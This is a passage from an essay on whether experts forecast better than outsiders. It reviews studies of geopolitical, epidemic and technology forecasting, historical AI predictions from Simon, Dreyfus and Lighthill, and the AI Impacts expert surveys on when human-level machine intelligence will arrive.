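| | Nuclear weapons: experts | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
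|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% that proved wrong | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

The nuclear experts clearly did better than the others. They also beat a rule that always predicted no change and a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, a figure nobody could have known in advance. The border experts had no advantage. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear questions.

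Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger they studied, since a frightening subject makes its experts more important. The nuclear experts did overestimate the spread of weapons, but less than the generalists did. This is some evidence that people who work on a risk don't always exaggerate it, though it comes from a handful of people in one field.

The advantage also depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status during the period, so forecasters scored well by giving those three high probabilities and other countries low ones. Participants could answer only in steps of 10% and were told to round small risks up or down. Of their answers, 65% were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

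They also checked whether people's probabilities for different periods fitted together. If an event has the same probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

An event with a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period got longer. Tetlock and colleagues credit the nuclear experts with better logic here, but expertise made no significant difference in their regression across both subjects.

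In 1997, the nuclear experts also put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25 years. The others said 13% and 18%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better). The two groups gave nearly the same estimates for the next 50 and 100 years, about 30% and 40%. The experts' better record on the shorter-range questions is therefore no reason to raise or lower the long-range estimates.

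### Experiments and epidemics

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested whether ordinary academic credentials predict accuracy. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), they had nearly 10,000 online workers alternately press two keys for ten minutes under one of 18 arrangements. Some workers earned more for each press, some earned money for a charity, and others received only encouragement. DellaVigna and Pope then showed 208 academic experts in economics and psychology the results of three arrangements and asked them to predict the average number of presses in the other 15. They also asked students and online workers to predict those 15 averages.

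The experts as a group made smaller errors than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the arrangements from least to most effective. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with this kind of experiment did not predict which experts would be accurate. The average of all the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

The people in this study who had few citations were still academics who knew the research, so the study is no evidence that a complete outsider would forecast as well as a professor. It is better evidence against using citations to rank people who already know a field. If deep learning is similar, the most-cited researcher may be no better at forecasting than a colleague unknown outside the field. But DellaVigna and Pope asked about the outcome of a ten-minute task they had described in full, and a forecast of HLMI involves far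 more unknowns.

Experts forecast the COVID-19 pandemic better than laypeople did. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the British public for *How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2021). Each participant predicted four numbers for the end of that year, covering infections, deaths and how deadly the disease would be. They also gave a range for each number that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

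The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the public, even when Recchia and colleagues compared them only with the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test. But they badly underestimated the pandemic. Across four questions, a well-calibrated person's 75% ranges should contain the right answer three times on average, whereas the experts' ranges contained it 1.8 times.

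Recchia and colleagues did not survey a group like Tetlock's dilettantes. People who are good with numbers may know nothing about how diseases spread, so the survey is strong evidence that some relevant knowledge helps, but it provides little evidence about how well an economist or physicist who had spent March 2020 reading epidemiology would have forecast. The expert group also combined epidemiologists with statisticians, who might count as outsiders under a stricter definition.

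### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

Admirers of generalist forecasters often say that superforecasters using public information were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. If that were true, it would be impressive evidence that forecasting skill can replace inside knowledge.

The claim comes from a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Tetlock helped lead one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and labelled the top 2% each year superforecasters. The intelligence agencies had their own prediction market, where staff traded contracts on future events and the price served as the forecast. Someone leaked early results to the columnist David Ignatius, who published the comparison in 2013.

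Leech and Yagudin traced the claim to an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, the source most people cite for it. The paper compared forecasts by Good Judgment Project volunteers with those from the analysts' market on 139 geopolitical questions. On a version of the Brier score, the project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23, so the volunteers' error was about 35% lower.

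But the best method drew on a much larger group of volunteers than just the superforecasters, gave more weight to those with good records and relevant expertise, and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Leech and Yagudin first called the winners superforecasters, but changed the wording after a reader objected. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that no group in the paper was made up only of superforecasters.

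The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. When the volunteers traded in a prediction market, as the analysts had, they did about as well. Goldstein and colleagues found that a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Leech and Yagudin think that at least part of the 35% came from the method of combining forecasts. They think the analysts might have improved a lot with the same method, but nobody has tested this.

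The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a paper on intelligence forecasting, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been trading on the price of the rouble. If so, the comparison was partly between two groups of generalists, one with security clearances.

According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best volunteer forecasters scored higher than the rest on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and they spent longer on their forecasts. After a few hours' reading, some of them may have known as much about a question as the analyst trading on it.

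Leech and Yagudin found few studies that compare generalist forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only an unpublished extension of that study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Leech and Yagudin suspected that subject knowledge might matter more in a complicated field such as machine learning. They suggested recruiting machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, though with only 40% confidence. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the studies they cited included no superforecasters, and that the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together.

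Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored forecasts that analysts had made in their ordinary intelligence reports. They collected 3,622 forecasts and were able to convert phrases such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 of them. Those 2,013 showed very good calibration and discrimination, and if anything the analysts were underconfident. The analysts were forecasting as part of their normal jobs, which may explain why they did so much better than Tetlock's experts. But nobody else answered the same questions, so the scores don't show whether an outsider would have done as well.

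In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Joseph Stastny and Paul Lehner asked readers to estimate the probabilities implied by 41 intelligence reports, then compared these estimates with prices on the analysts' prediction market. The market was more accurate. However, Mandel pointed out that some readers' estimates scored far worse than others', with averages from 0.145 to 0.362, and that readers who forecast well themselves also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. Some reports might therefore have scored badly because their readers misjudged the probabilities they implied.

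Even so, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe the agencies' use of crowd forecasts as negligible. They argue that crowds should supplement traditional analysis rather than replace it.

### When experience improves judgment

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made remarkably good snap decisions. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on two conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust. The environment has to be regular enough for early signs to predict later outcomes, and the expert needs plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn what those signs mean.

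The firefighters Klein studied met both conditions, because fires follow physical laws and a commander who misreads one finds out within minutes. Someone who predicts the politics of the next twenty years meets neither, because history doesn't repeat itself closely enough and the outcome comes too late to learn much from. People can feel equally sure in both situations, so their confidence is no guide to whether their judgment is reliable.

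Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. Researchers whose forecasts steer investment towards a technology could fool themselves in a milder way, if their enthusiasm helps bring about the progress they predicted.

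James Shanteau had reached a similar view in *Competence in Experts* (1992) by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, chess masters, livestock judges and accountants tended to perform well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and stockbrokers tended to perform badly. Shanteau thought the nature of the task explained much of the difference. Experts do better when they judge things rather than human behaviour, face the same problem repeatedly, get feedback, and can break the problem into parts.

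These conditions help explain why DellaVigna and Pope's professors gained so little from seniority. An economist may run only a few experiments a year, each different, and may never write down a prediction beforehand. The conditions fit the nuclear experts less well, since weapons programmes are rare and take decades. But those experts could reason explicitly about which governments had reactors, enemies and a reason to build a bomb. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a forecaster without useful intuitions can still do well with good data and a sensible method.

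A person can meet the conditions for one task but not for another. A deep-learning researcher who changes a training method may learn within days whether it worked, but she gets no such feedback on a forecast of HLMI.

### Old forecasts of technology

Long lists of old technology forecasts seem like an obvious way to test people who predict decades ahead. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century, ranging from business computers to programmed dreams. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge how many had arrived on time.

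Albright found that fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had come true, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were right, well above the rate in any other field. He attributed this to the long, steady trend of computing getting cheaper and more powerful. Kahn and Wiener weren't computer engineers, so their success suggests that outsiders can forecast a technology decades ahead if its progress is regular and they notice the trend. But Albright had no matching list from engineers, so he could not say whether insiders would have done better.

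Scoring this list also depends on what "very likely" meant, because Kahn and Wiener gave no individual probabilities. Suppose, as an illustration, that it meant 85%. If half the forecasts came true, the average Brier score would be 0.37, worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by saying 50% every time. For the computing forecasts alone, an 80% success rate would give a much better score of 0.16.

Old forecasts are also often too vague to mark as true or false, as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found when it looked into long-range forecasting. A judge who knows the outcome can easily read a vague forecast generously or harshly without meaning to. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check, because the necessary data are secret, unreliable or no longer published.

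Publishers and archives are also more likely to keep the predictions of famous people, and later writers like to quote the brilliant and absurd ones. Even a complete list contains only the events its makers thought to include. Old lists are especially poor for comparing insiders with outsiders, because the two groups rarely made predictions about the same things.

In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two co-authors used a larger and more varied collection of forecasts to test whether nine features of a forecast were linked to its accuracy. Only method and time horizon clearly were. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

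When forecasts came from consulting experts, a larger share of the predicted events eventually happened, though often not on the predicted date. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. However, the experts may have made safer predictions, which would produce the same pattern. If the conclusion is right, a practitioner's opinion is worth more on whether a machine could ever do a job than on when it will start.

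Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported more encouraging results for long forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They had experts assess predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, and found large differences between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects. The study is evidence that people who follow a field can sometimes forecast it twenty years ahead, but it has no group of outsiders to compare them with, and military planners can make their own forecasts come true by paying for the equipment.

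The fairest comparison of this kind is in energy, where prices are on record and researchers had asked experts for numerical forecasts in advance. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past estimates of what six technologies would cost with the actual costs in 2019. They then worked out what two simple statistical models would have predicted from the data available at the time.

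One model used Moore's law, in the general sense that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The other used Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a steady percentage every time total production doubles. If that percentage is *r*, then after *n* doublings:

cost = starting cost × (1 − *r*)^*n*

If the cost falls 20% with each doubling, three doublings reduce it to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its starting level. To forecast the cost in a given year, the user also has to estimate how much people will produce by then.

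Overall, the models' central forecasts were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the real costs much more often. Both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and market changes had sped up progress in ways that neither the experts' forecasts nor the old data reflected.

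This result counts against unaided expert judgment, but it doesn't show that outsiders would have done better, since Meng and colleagues didn't ask any. Either an outsider or an expert could have used the same formulas. Someone still had to decide which costs to measure and whether the old trend would continue, and a person who knew the industry might have made those choices better. Meng and colleagues also forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

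## Who forecast AI correctly before deep learning?

Some of the oldest AI forecasts with deadlines came from the field's founders. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who was writing some of the first reasoning programs with Allen Newell, said that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

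The chess prediction was off by thirty years, since IBM's Deep Blue first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997. No computer had proved an important new theorem by November 1967. The music prediction is hard to judge because the answer depends on which critics you ask. Most psychological theories in 1967 were not computer programs.

Other insiders were just as hopeful. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. According to *The Lighthill Report 1973*, an online history, Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. "A generation" is vague, but on any ordinary reading it had passed by the late 1990s.

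Minsky had also helped to organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The organisers' proposal said that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, graded five predictions, starting with this one. They thought the organisers were as expert as anyone could have been. The organisers included Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. A careful observer in 1955 should have trusted them, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than the organisers expected.

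Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers had seen computers do difficult mathematics and assumed that tasks people find easy, such as understanding English, would be no harder for computers. The grade is a little harsh, because "a significant advance" on "one or more" problems is too vague to score. But the explanation is useful because it describes experts who had plenty of feedback on one kind of task and used it to predict another.

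### What Dreyfus got right

The best-known outsider of the period was Hubert Dreyfus, the Berkeley philosopher. According to Brey (2001), his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, which hired Dreyfus through this connection to evaluate Newell and Simon's work.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus argued that AI researchers kept having early successes and then getting stuck. He found this pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Newell and Simon's chess program, for example, had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. A geometry program had found a proof that a leading scientist said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who had published it in about AD 300. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation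 in ten years and still had no system that translated well.

Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. The programs of the day used explicit facts and rules to search for a sequence of steps that led to a solution. This works when somebody can list everything that matters. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past races, but sometimes the deciding fact is that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A person can notice this without first checking every other possibility. A programmer would have to list every fact that might ever matter, which is impossible, or accept that the program will sometimes miss the one that counts. Language poses a similar problem, because neighbouring words depend on each other for their meaning.

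He therefore expected digital computers to do well at rote tasks and simple games with fixed rules, but to make little progress at chess and Go, which have too many possibilities to search. He thought everyday activities, such as understanding a natural language or recognising distorted patterns, were completely beyond computers.

Armstrong and colleagues call much of what Dreyfus wrote astoundingly prescient for 1965. He predicted that the optimism about AI would fade, and it did. He said that ambiguity and context would be the main obstacles, and researchers who wrote rules by hand struggled with both for decades. But Armstrong and colleagues say that people in 1965 had good reason to doubt him, since he had no relevant expertise and was contradicting nearly everyone who had it.

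Dreyfus predicted which problems would hold researchers up, which is hard to put down to luck and which nobody could have done just by always saying "not yet". That his forecasts beat Simon's is weaker evidence of skill, because always saying "not yet" would have beaten Simon too, just as rules that predicted no change beat many of Tetlock's experts.

Dreyfus's paper did little to persuade the people he was criticising. He had compared them to alchemists, and Newell and Simon attacked the paper vigorously. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on Dreyfus's charges against Simon. Armstrong and colleagues quote a historian's view that researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's suggestions much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

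### What later systems overturned

Dreyfus also wrote that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that nobody could yet work directly towards building an intelligent machine. He thought that building one would eventually require machines that weren't digital. He was wrong about the limits of digital computers. They mastered chess first, through faster search rather than learning. Neural networks running on digital computers then did well at much of what he had called intractable. In a set of lecture notes, *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviewed Dreyfus's four areas and judged that neural networks now outperformed people in all of them except problem solving, where they have since improved a good deal.

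Dreyfus had considered simulating the brain on a digital computer and dismissed the idea. He accepted that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including a brain. But he said that nobody knew the brain's equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. Deep-learning engineers don't need those equations, because they simulate a much simpler network and set its weights by training.

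Dreyfus also quoted Shannon's suggestion that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual parts don't carry out simple, easily described functions. That is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus was right that explicit rules would not be enough, but he assumed that such a computer would have to be a new kind of machine, when it could be a program on an ordinary one.

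In his later book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that people's unconscious skills could never be fully captured in formal rules. A trained neural network is a program that follows exact arithmetical steps, so his claim survives only if "formal rules" means rules that a person could state. His defenders can reasonably say that deep learning supports him in that sense, since nobody writes down rules for recognising a face, but the claim is then about one way of programming computers rather than about computers in general.

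### Lighthill's two months

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council wanted an independent view of AI, so it deliberately chose an outsider, the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth organisers, introduced Lighthill as a famous hydrodynamicist in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill agreed to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

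Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting or translate. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called building robots, covered general-purpose imitations of human abilities and was supposed to link the other two. He thought A and C had made respectable progress but B had disappointed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years A would become ordinary applied engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B.

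When those 25 years ended, in about 1998, researchers had not abandoned robots or general-purpose AI, so he was wrong about B. His forecast for A was better, but he missed where some of the progress would come from. He had put neural-network models in category C, as a way to study the brain, and said A and C had only a minor overlap. Before the 25 years were up, researchers at Bell Labs had used neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and reading handwriting was one of his examples of a hard problem in category A.

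Lighthill's report also affected the progress it was forecasting. Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly afterwards. Slow British progress in the following years is therefore poor evidence that Lighthill was right. Bushell also questions how independent the report was, because the council had given Lighthill a strong steer about what it expected him to find.

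Lighthill was an outsider, but the insiders disagreed among themselves. Donald Michie, who ran the AI department at Edinburgh, wrote an impassioned defence of its work, but his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins had been a professor of theoretical chemistry before he moved into AI, and had always thought of AI mainly as a tool for understanding the brain.

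### Did philosophers predict better than computer scientists?

A press report on Stuart Armstrong's research claimed that philosophers' predictions about AI were more accurate than computer scientists'. Dreyfus seems to be an example, and at first so does John Searle, another Berkeley philosopher.

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are convincing, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. He said explicitly that this put no limit on what computers could do, so his argument is an odd one to treat as a forecast.

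Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless extracted three predictions from Searle's paper:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who rely on manipulating symbols, the dominant approach of the time, will not succeed.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does.

They marked the first two correct and said it was too early to judge the third. The correct marks seem generous. Their evidence for both is that researchers moved away from symbolic AI, which does not show that philosophy helped anyone design a better system. They also wrote the predictions themselves, more than thirty years later, when they already knew that symbolic AI had declined.

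The case studies can't support the press claim because Armstrong and colleagues picked famous predictions, not a fair sample of what each profession had said. The other two predictions were by living forecasters, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and Steve Omohundro. Volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 correct. Armstrong and colleagues thought Omohundro's argument about dangerous AI worked better as a warning than as a prediction. The same paper mentions the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had argued from a theorem in logic that AI was impossible. Armstrong later distanced himself from the press claim, saying that some philosophical arguments about AI were pretty good but that he would not have praised philosophical arguments in general.

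His larger dataset doesn't support it either, because it had a label for forecasts based on a philosophical argument but none for forecasts made by philosophers.

### The spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used that dataset to make a much more influential claim. The organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had compiled the dataset, which contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when someone had given a range.

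Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 forecasts they classed as expert with 33 they classed as non-expert. About 34% of the expert forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-expert ones. Fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala allowed that experts might still be more accurate, but concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything. The 2014 paper repeated the finding.

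In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts notes that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached the forecast, with options such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 forecasts had the label "expert authority", the same as the supposed number of experts.

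That label apparently covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them, so an expert who used a model counted as a non-expert. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who work on AI, were in the non-expert group, while Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were in the expert group. Five people, including Kurzweil, were in both. Sotala thought this must be what had happened, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was based on an error.

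Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously mislabeled, so the label was somewhat related to expertise. But the comparison was too muddled to reveal much about experts. AI Impacts had sorted the people in the dataset into four groups, and Armstrong calculated how far away each group had predicted human-level AI to be. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives each group's median forecast, counting only forecasts made since 2000.

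| Group | Median year for human-level AI | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers, who work specifically on human-level AI, expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. Outsiders disagreed even more, with the futurists' median 70 years earlier than the other outsiders'. An average of all outsiders would hide that futurists' forecasts were similar to AGI researchers', while the other outsiders were more sceptical than either group of researchers.

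We can't tell from these figures which group was right, because most of the dates are still ahead. AI Impacts suggests that some groups may know more than others, or that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to choose it as a career. Armstrong also warned that the data were incredibly sparse. He thought one pattern still held after the correction: every group except "everyone else" tended to put AI 10 to 25 years away. This might be a shared habit of researchers and futurists, but the corrected data are no reason to think that experts and non-experts forecast alike.

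### When the credentials changed

For most of this period, someone could be a leading expert on AI and know little about neural networks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two rival schools. One manipulated symbols, relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other simulated networks of neurons, relied on statistics and took learning as its model.

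Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose research later made deep learning work, began their careers when the symbolic school dominated AI. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on how far to trust the three men, notes that they kept working on neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the field produced very little. The current boom began with an image-recognition system that Hinton and two students built in 2012. At about that time, most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents still did not list neural networks as a promising approach.

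Deferring to the most senior AI researchers would have meant giving neural networks little weight in 2005 and a lot of weight in 2015. AI credentials partly reflect which methods are in favour at the time, so today's deep-learning credentials could also become outdated.

A novice in 2005 could still sensibly have favoured the majority's preferred method, provided she left some probability for the others. Most unpopular approaches stay unpopular for good reasons, but nobody could be sure then which would succeed. Suppose she gave the majority's favourite a 60% chance of leading to the next big advance and eight minority methods, including neural networks, 5% each. Her log score when neural networks succeeded would have been −3.0. Someone who trusted the majority enough to give neural networks only 0.1% would have scored worse, at −6.9.

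Choosing the right method is also different from predicting how fast it will improve. The essay on the pioneers credits them with backing neural networks, but suggests that they did so for the wrong reason. It argues that they wanted to imitate the brain, whereas the networks probably succeed because they can represent information in very rich ways. A reader replied that it was sensible to copy the brain because it is so capable. The reader has a point, but whatever their reason, the essay notes that the pioneers, like almost everyone else, failed to predict how quickly AI would advance in the years up to 2023.

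Simon was right that a computer would one day be the best chess player in the world, but his date was thirty years too early and his chess program used the wrong approach. Like the experts in Fye and colleagues' study, he was better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Dreyfus understood the weaknesses of the existing methods better than Simon did, but he was wrong about whether digital computers could ever overcome them.

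Someone who backed neural networks in 1985 only had to be right about what they could learn. To predict when they would succeed, she also had to know how quickly computers would get cheaper, since according to the essay, a lack of computing power held neural networks back for about fifteen years. An economist or a chip designer might have known more than she did about how fast prices would fall.

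## How good are machine-learning researchers at forecasting their own field?

Simon and Dreyfus were two people, and each had a theory to defend. Deep-learning researchers as a group have made far more forecasts, most of them in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Earlier polls relied on conference audiences or lists of famous names. Grace and her colleagues write to every author they can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. They began with two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the invitations to about 20,000. Most respondents are presumably machine-learning researchers, but some may not be, because two of the added conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, also publish older kinds of AI research.

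### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, someone might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues then find the gamma distribution closest to those three points. A gamma distribution is a smooth curve whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers, and here it gives a probability for the years the respondent didn't mention. They do this for every respondent, average the probabilities for each year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

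The 2047 date is easy to misread because it comes from an average. If one researcher gives high-level machine intelligence a 95% chance by 2047 and another gives it 5%, the average is 50%, although neither believes the odds are even. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around their curve shows how precisely they measured the average, not how much the researchers agree.

### Four rounds of dates

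AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the primary report on the latest round. The researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report that also gives the main figures.

| Round | Even chance of HLMI (every task) | Even chance of full automation of labour (every occupation) | Gap in years |
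|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do. The new venues don't explain the jump, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample answered much like everyone else. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so researchers had some reason to change their minds.

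Their dates for 32 nearer tasks that appeared in both rounds changed much less, moving earlier by an average of one year, while the wait for HLMI shrank by about a third. The 2022 HLMI date turned out to be a poor guide even to what the same kind of researcher would say a year later, though a large revision after important news isn't a fault in itself.

Sarma and colleagues find the move towards earlier dates more convincing because prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved the same way. They call these methods independent, which seems too strong, since traders and conference authors had all seen the same chatbots, and traders can read the surveys.

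### Why are occupations 69 years behind tasks?

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. The chance of full automation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. In all four rounds, respondents instead predicted that full automation would come more than half a century after HLMI.

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent only one of the two questions, so this gap doesn't show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But they assigned the questions at random, so the two large groups should have had about the same mix of opinions and given similar answers.

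The questions did differ in other ways. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents in the occupation group could have allowed for a war or a ban on research, though only a very pessimistic respondent would have added 69 years for that reason. Before answering the main question, the occupation group also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read the words "every task" and pictured ordinary office work.

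That is only a guess. If it is right, more thought went into the later date. But that date could also be too late, because researchers may give too much weight to a vivid example of a job that machines can't do. Tetlock's experts made the same kind of mistake when they overestimated the chance of Canada breaking up after imagining the details.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. Answers to either form are points on a curve of probability against year, and a person with settled beliefs would give the same curve either way. Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, includes the raw answers from 2023, and the table shows the median for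 each question.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labour) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50% likely answered 20. Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years put the chance at only 30% within 20 years, and didn't reach 50% until 40. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found waits of 17 and 34 years respectively, so the estimate doubled depending on how the question was asked. They had seen the same effect in 2016 and 2022.

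The two effects also add up. The typical researcher says 20 years when asked how long it will be until there is an even chance that machines can do every task, but 2% when asked for the chance that machines will be able to do every job in 20 years.

### A second analysis of the same answers

Adamczewski mainly wanted to find out how much the published dates depend on how Grace and colleagues processed the answers. He began with the gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through three points. In the worst cases, the fitting procedure matched two points and ignored the third. For one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the pooled result barely changed.

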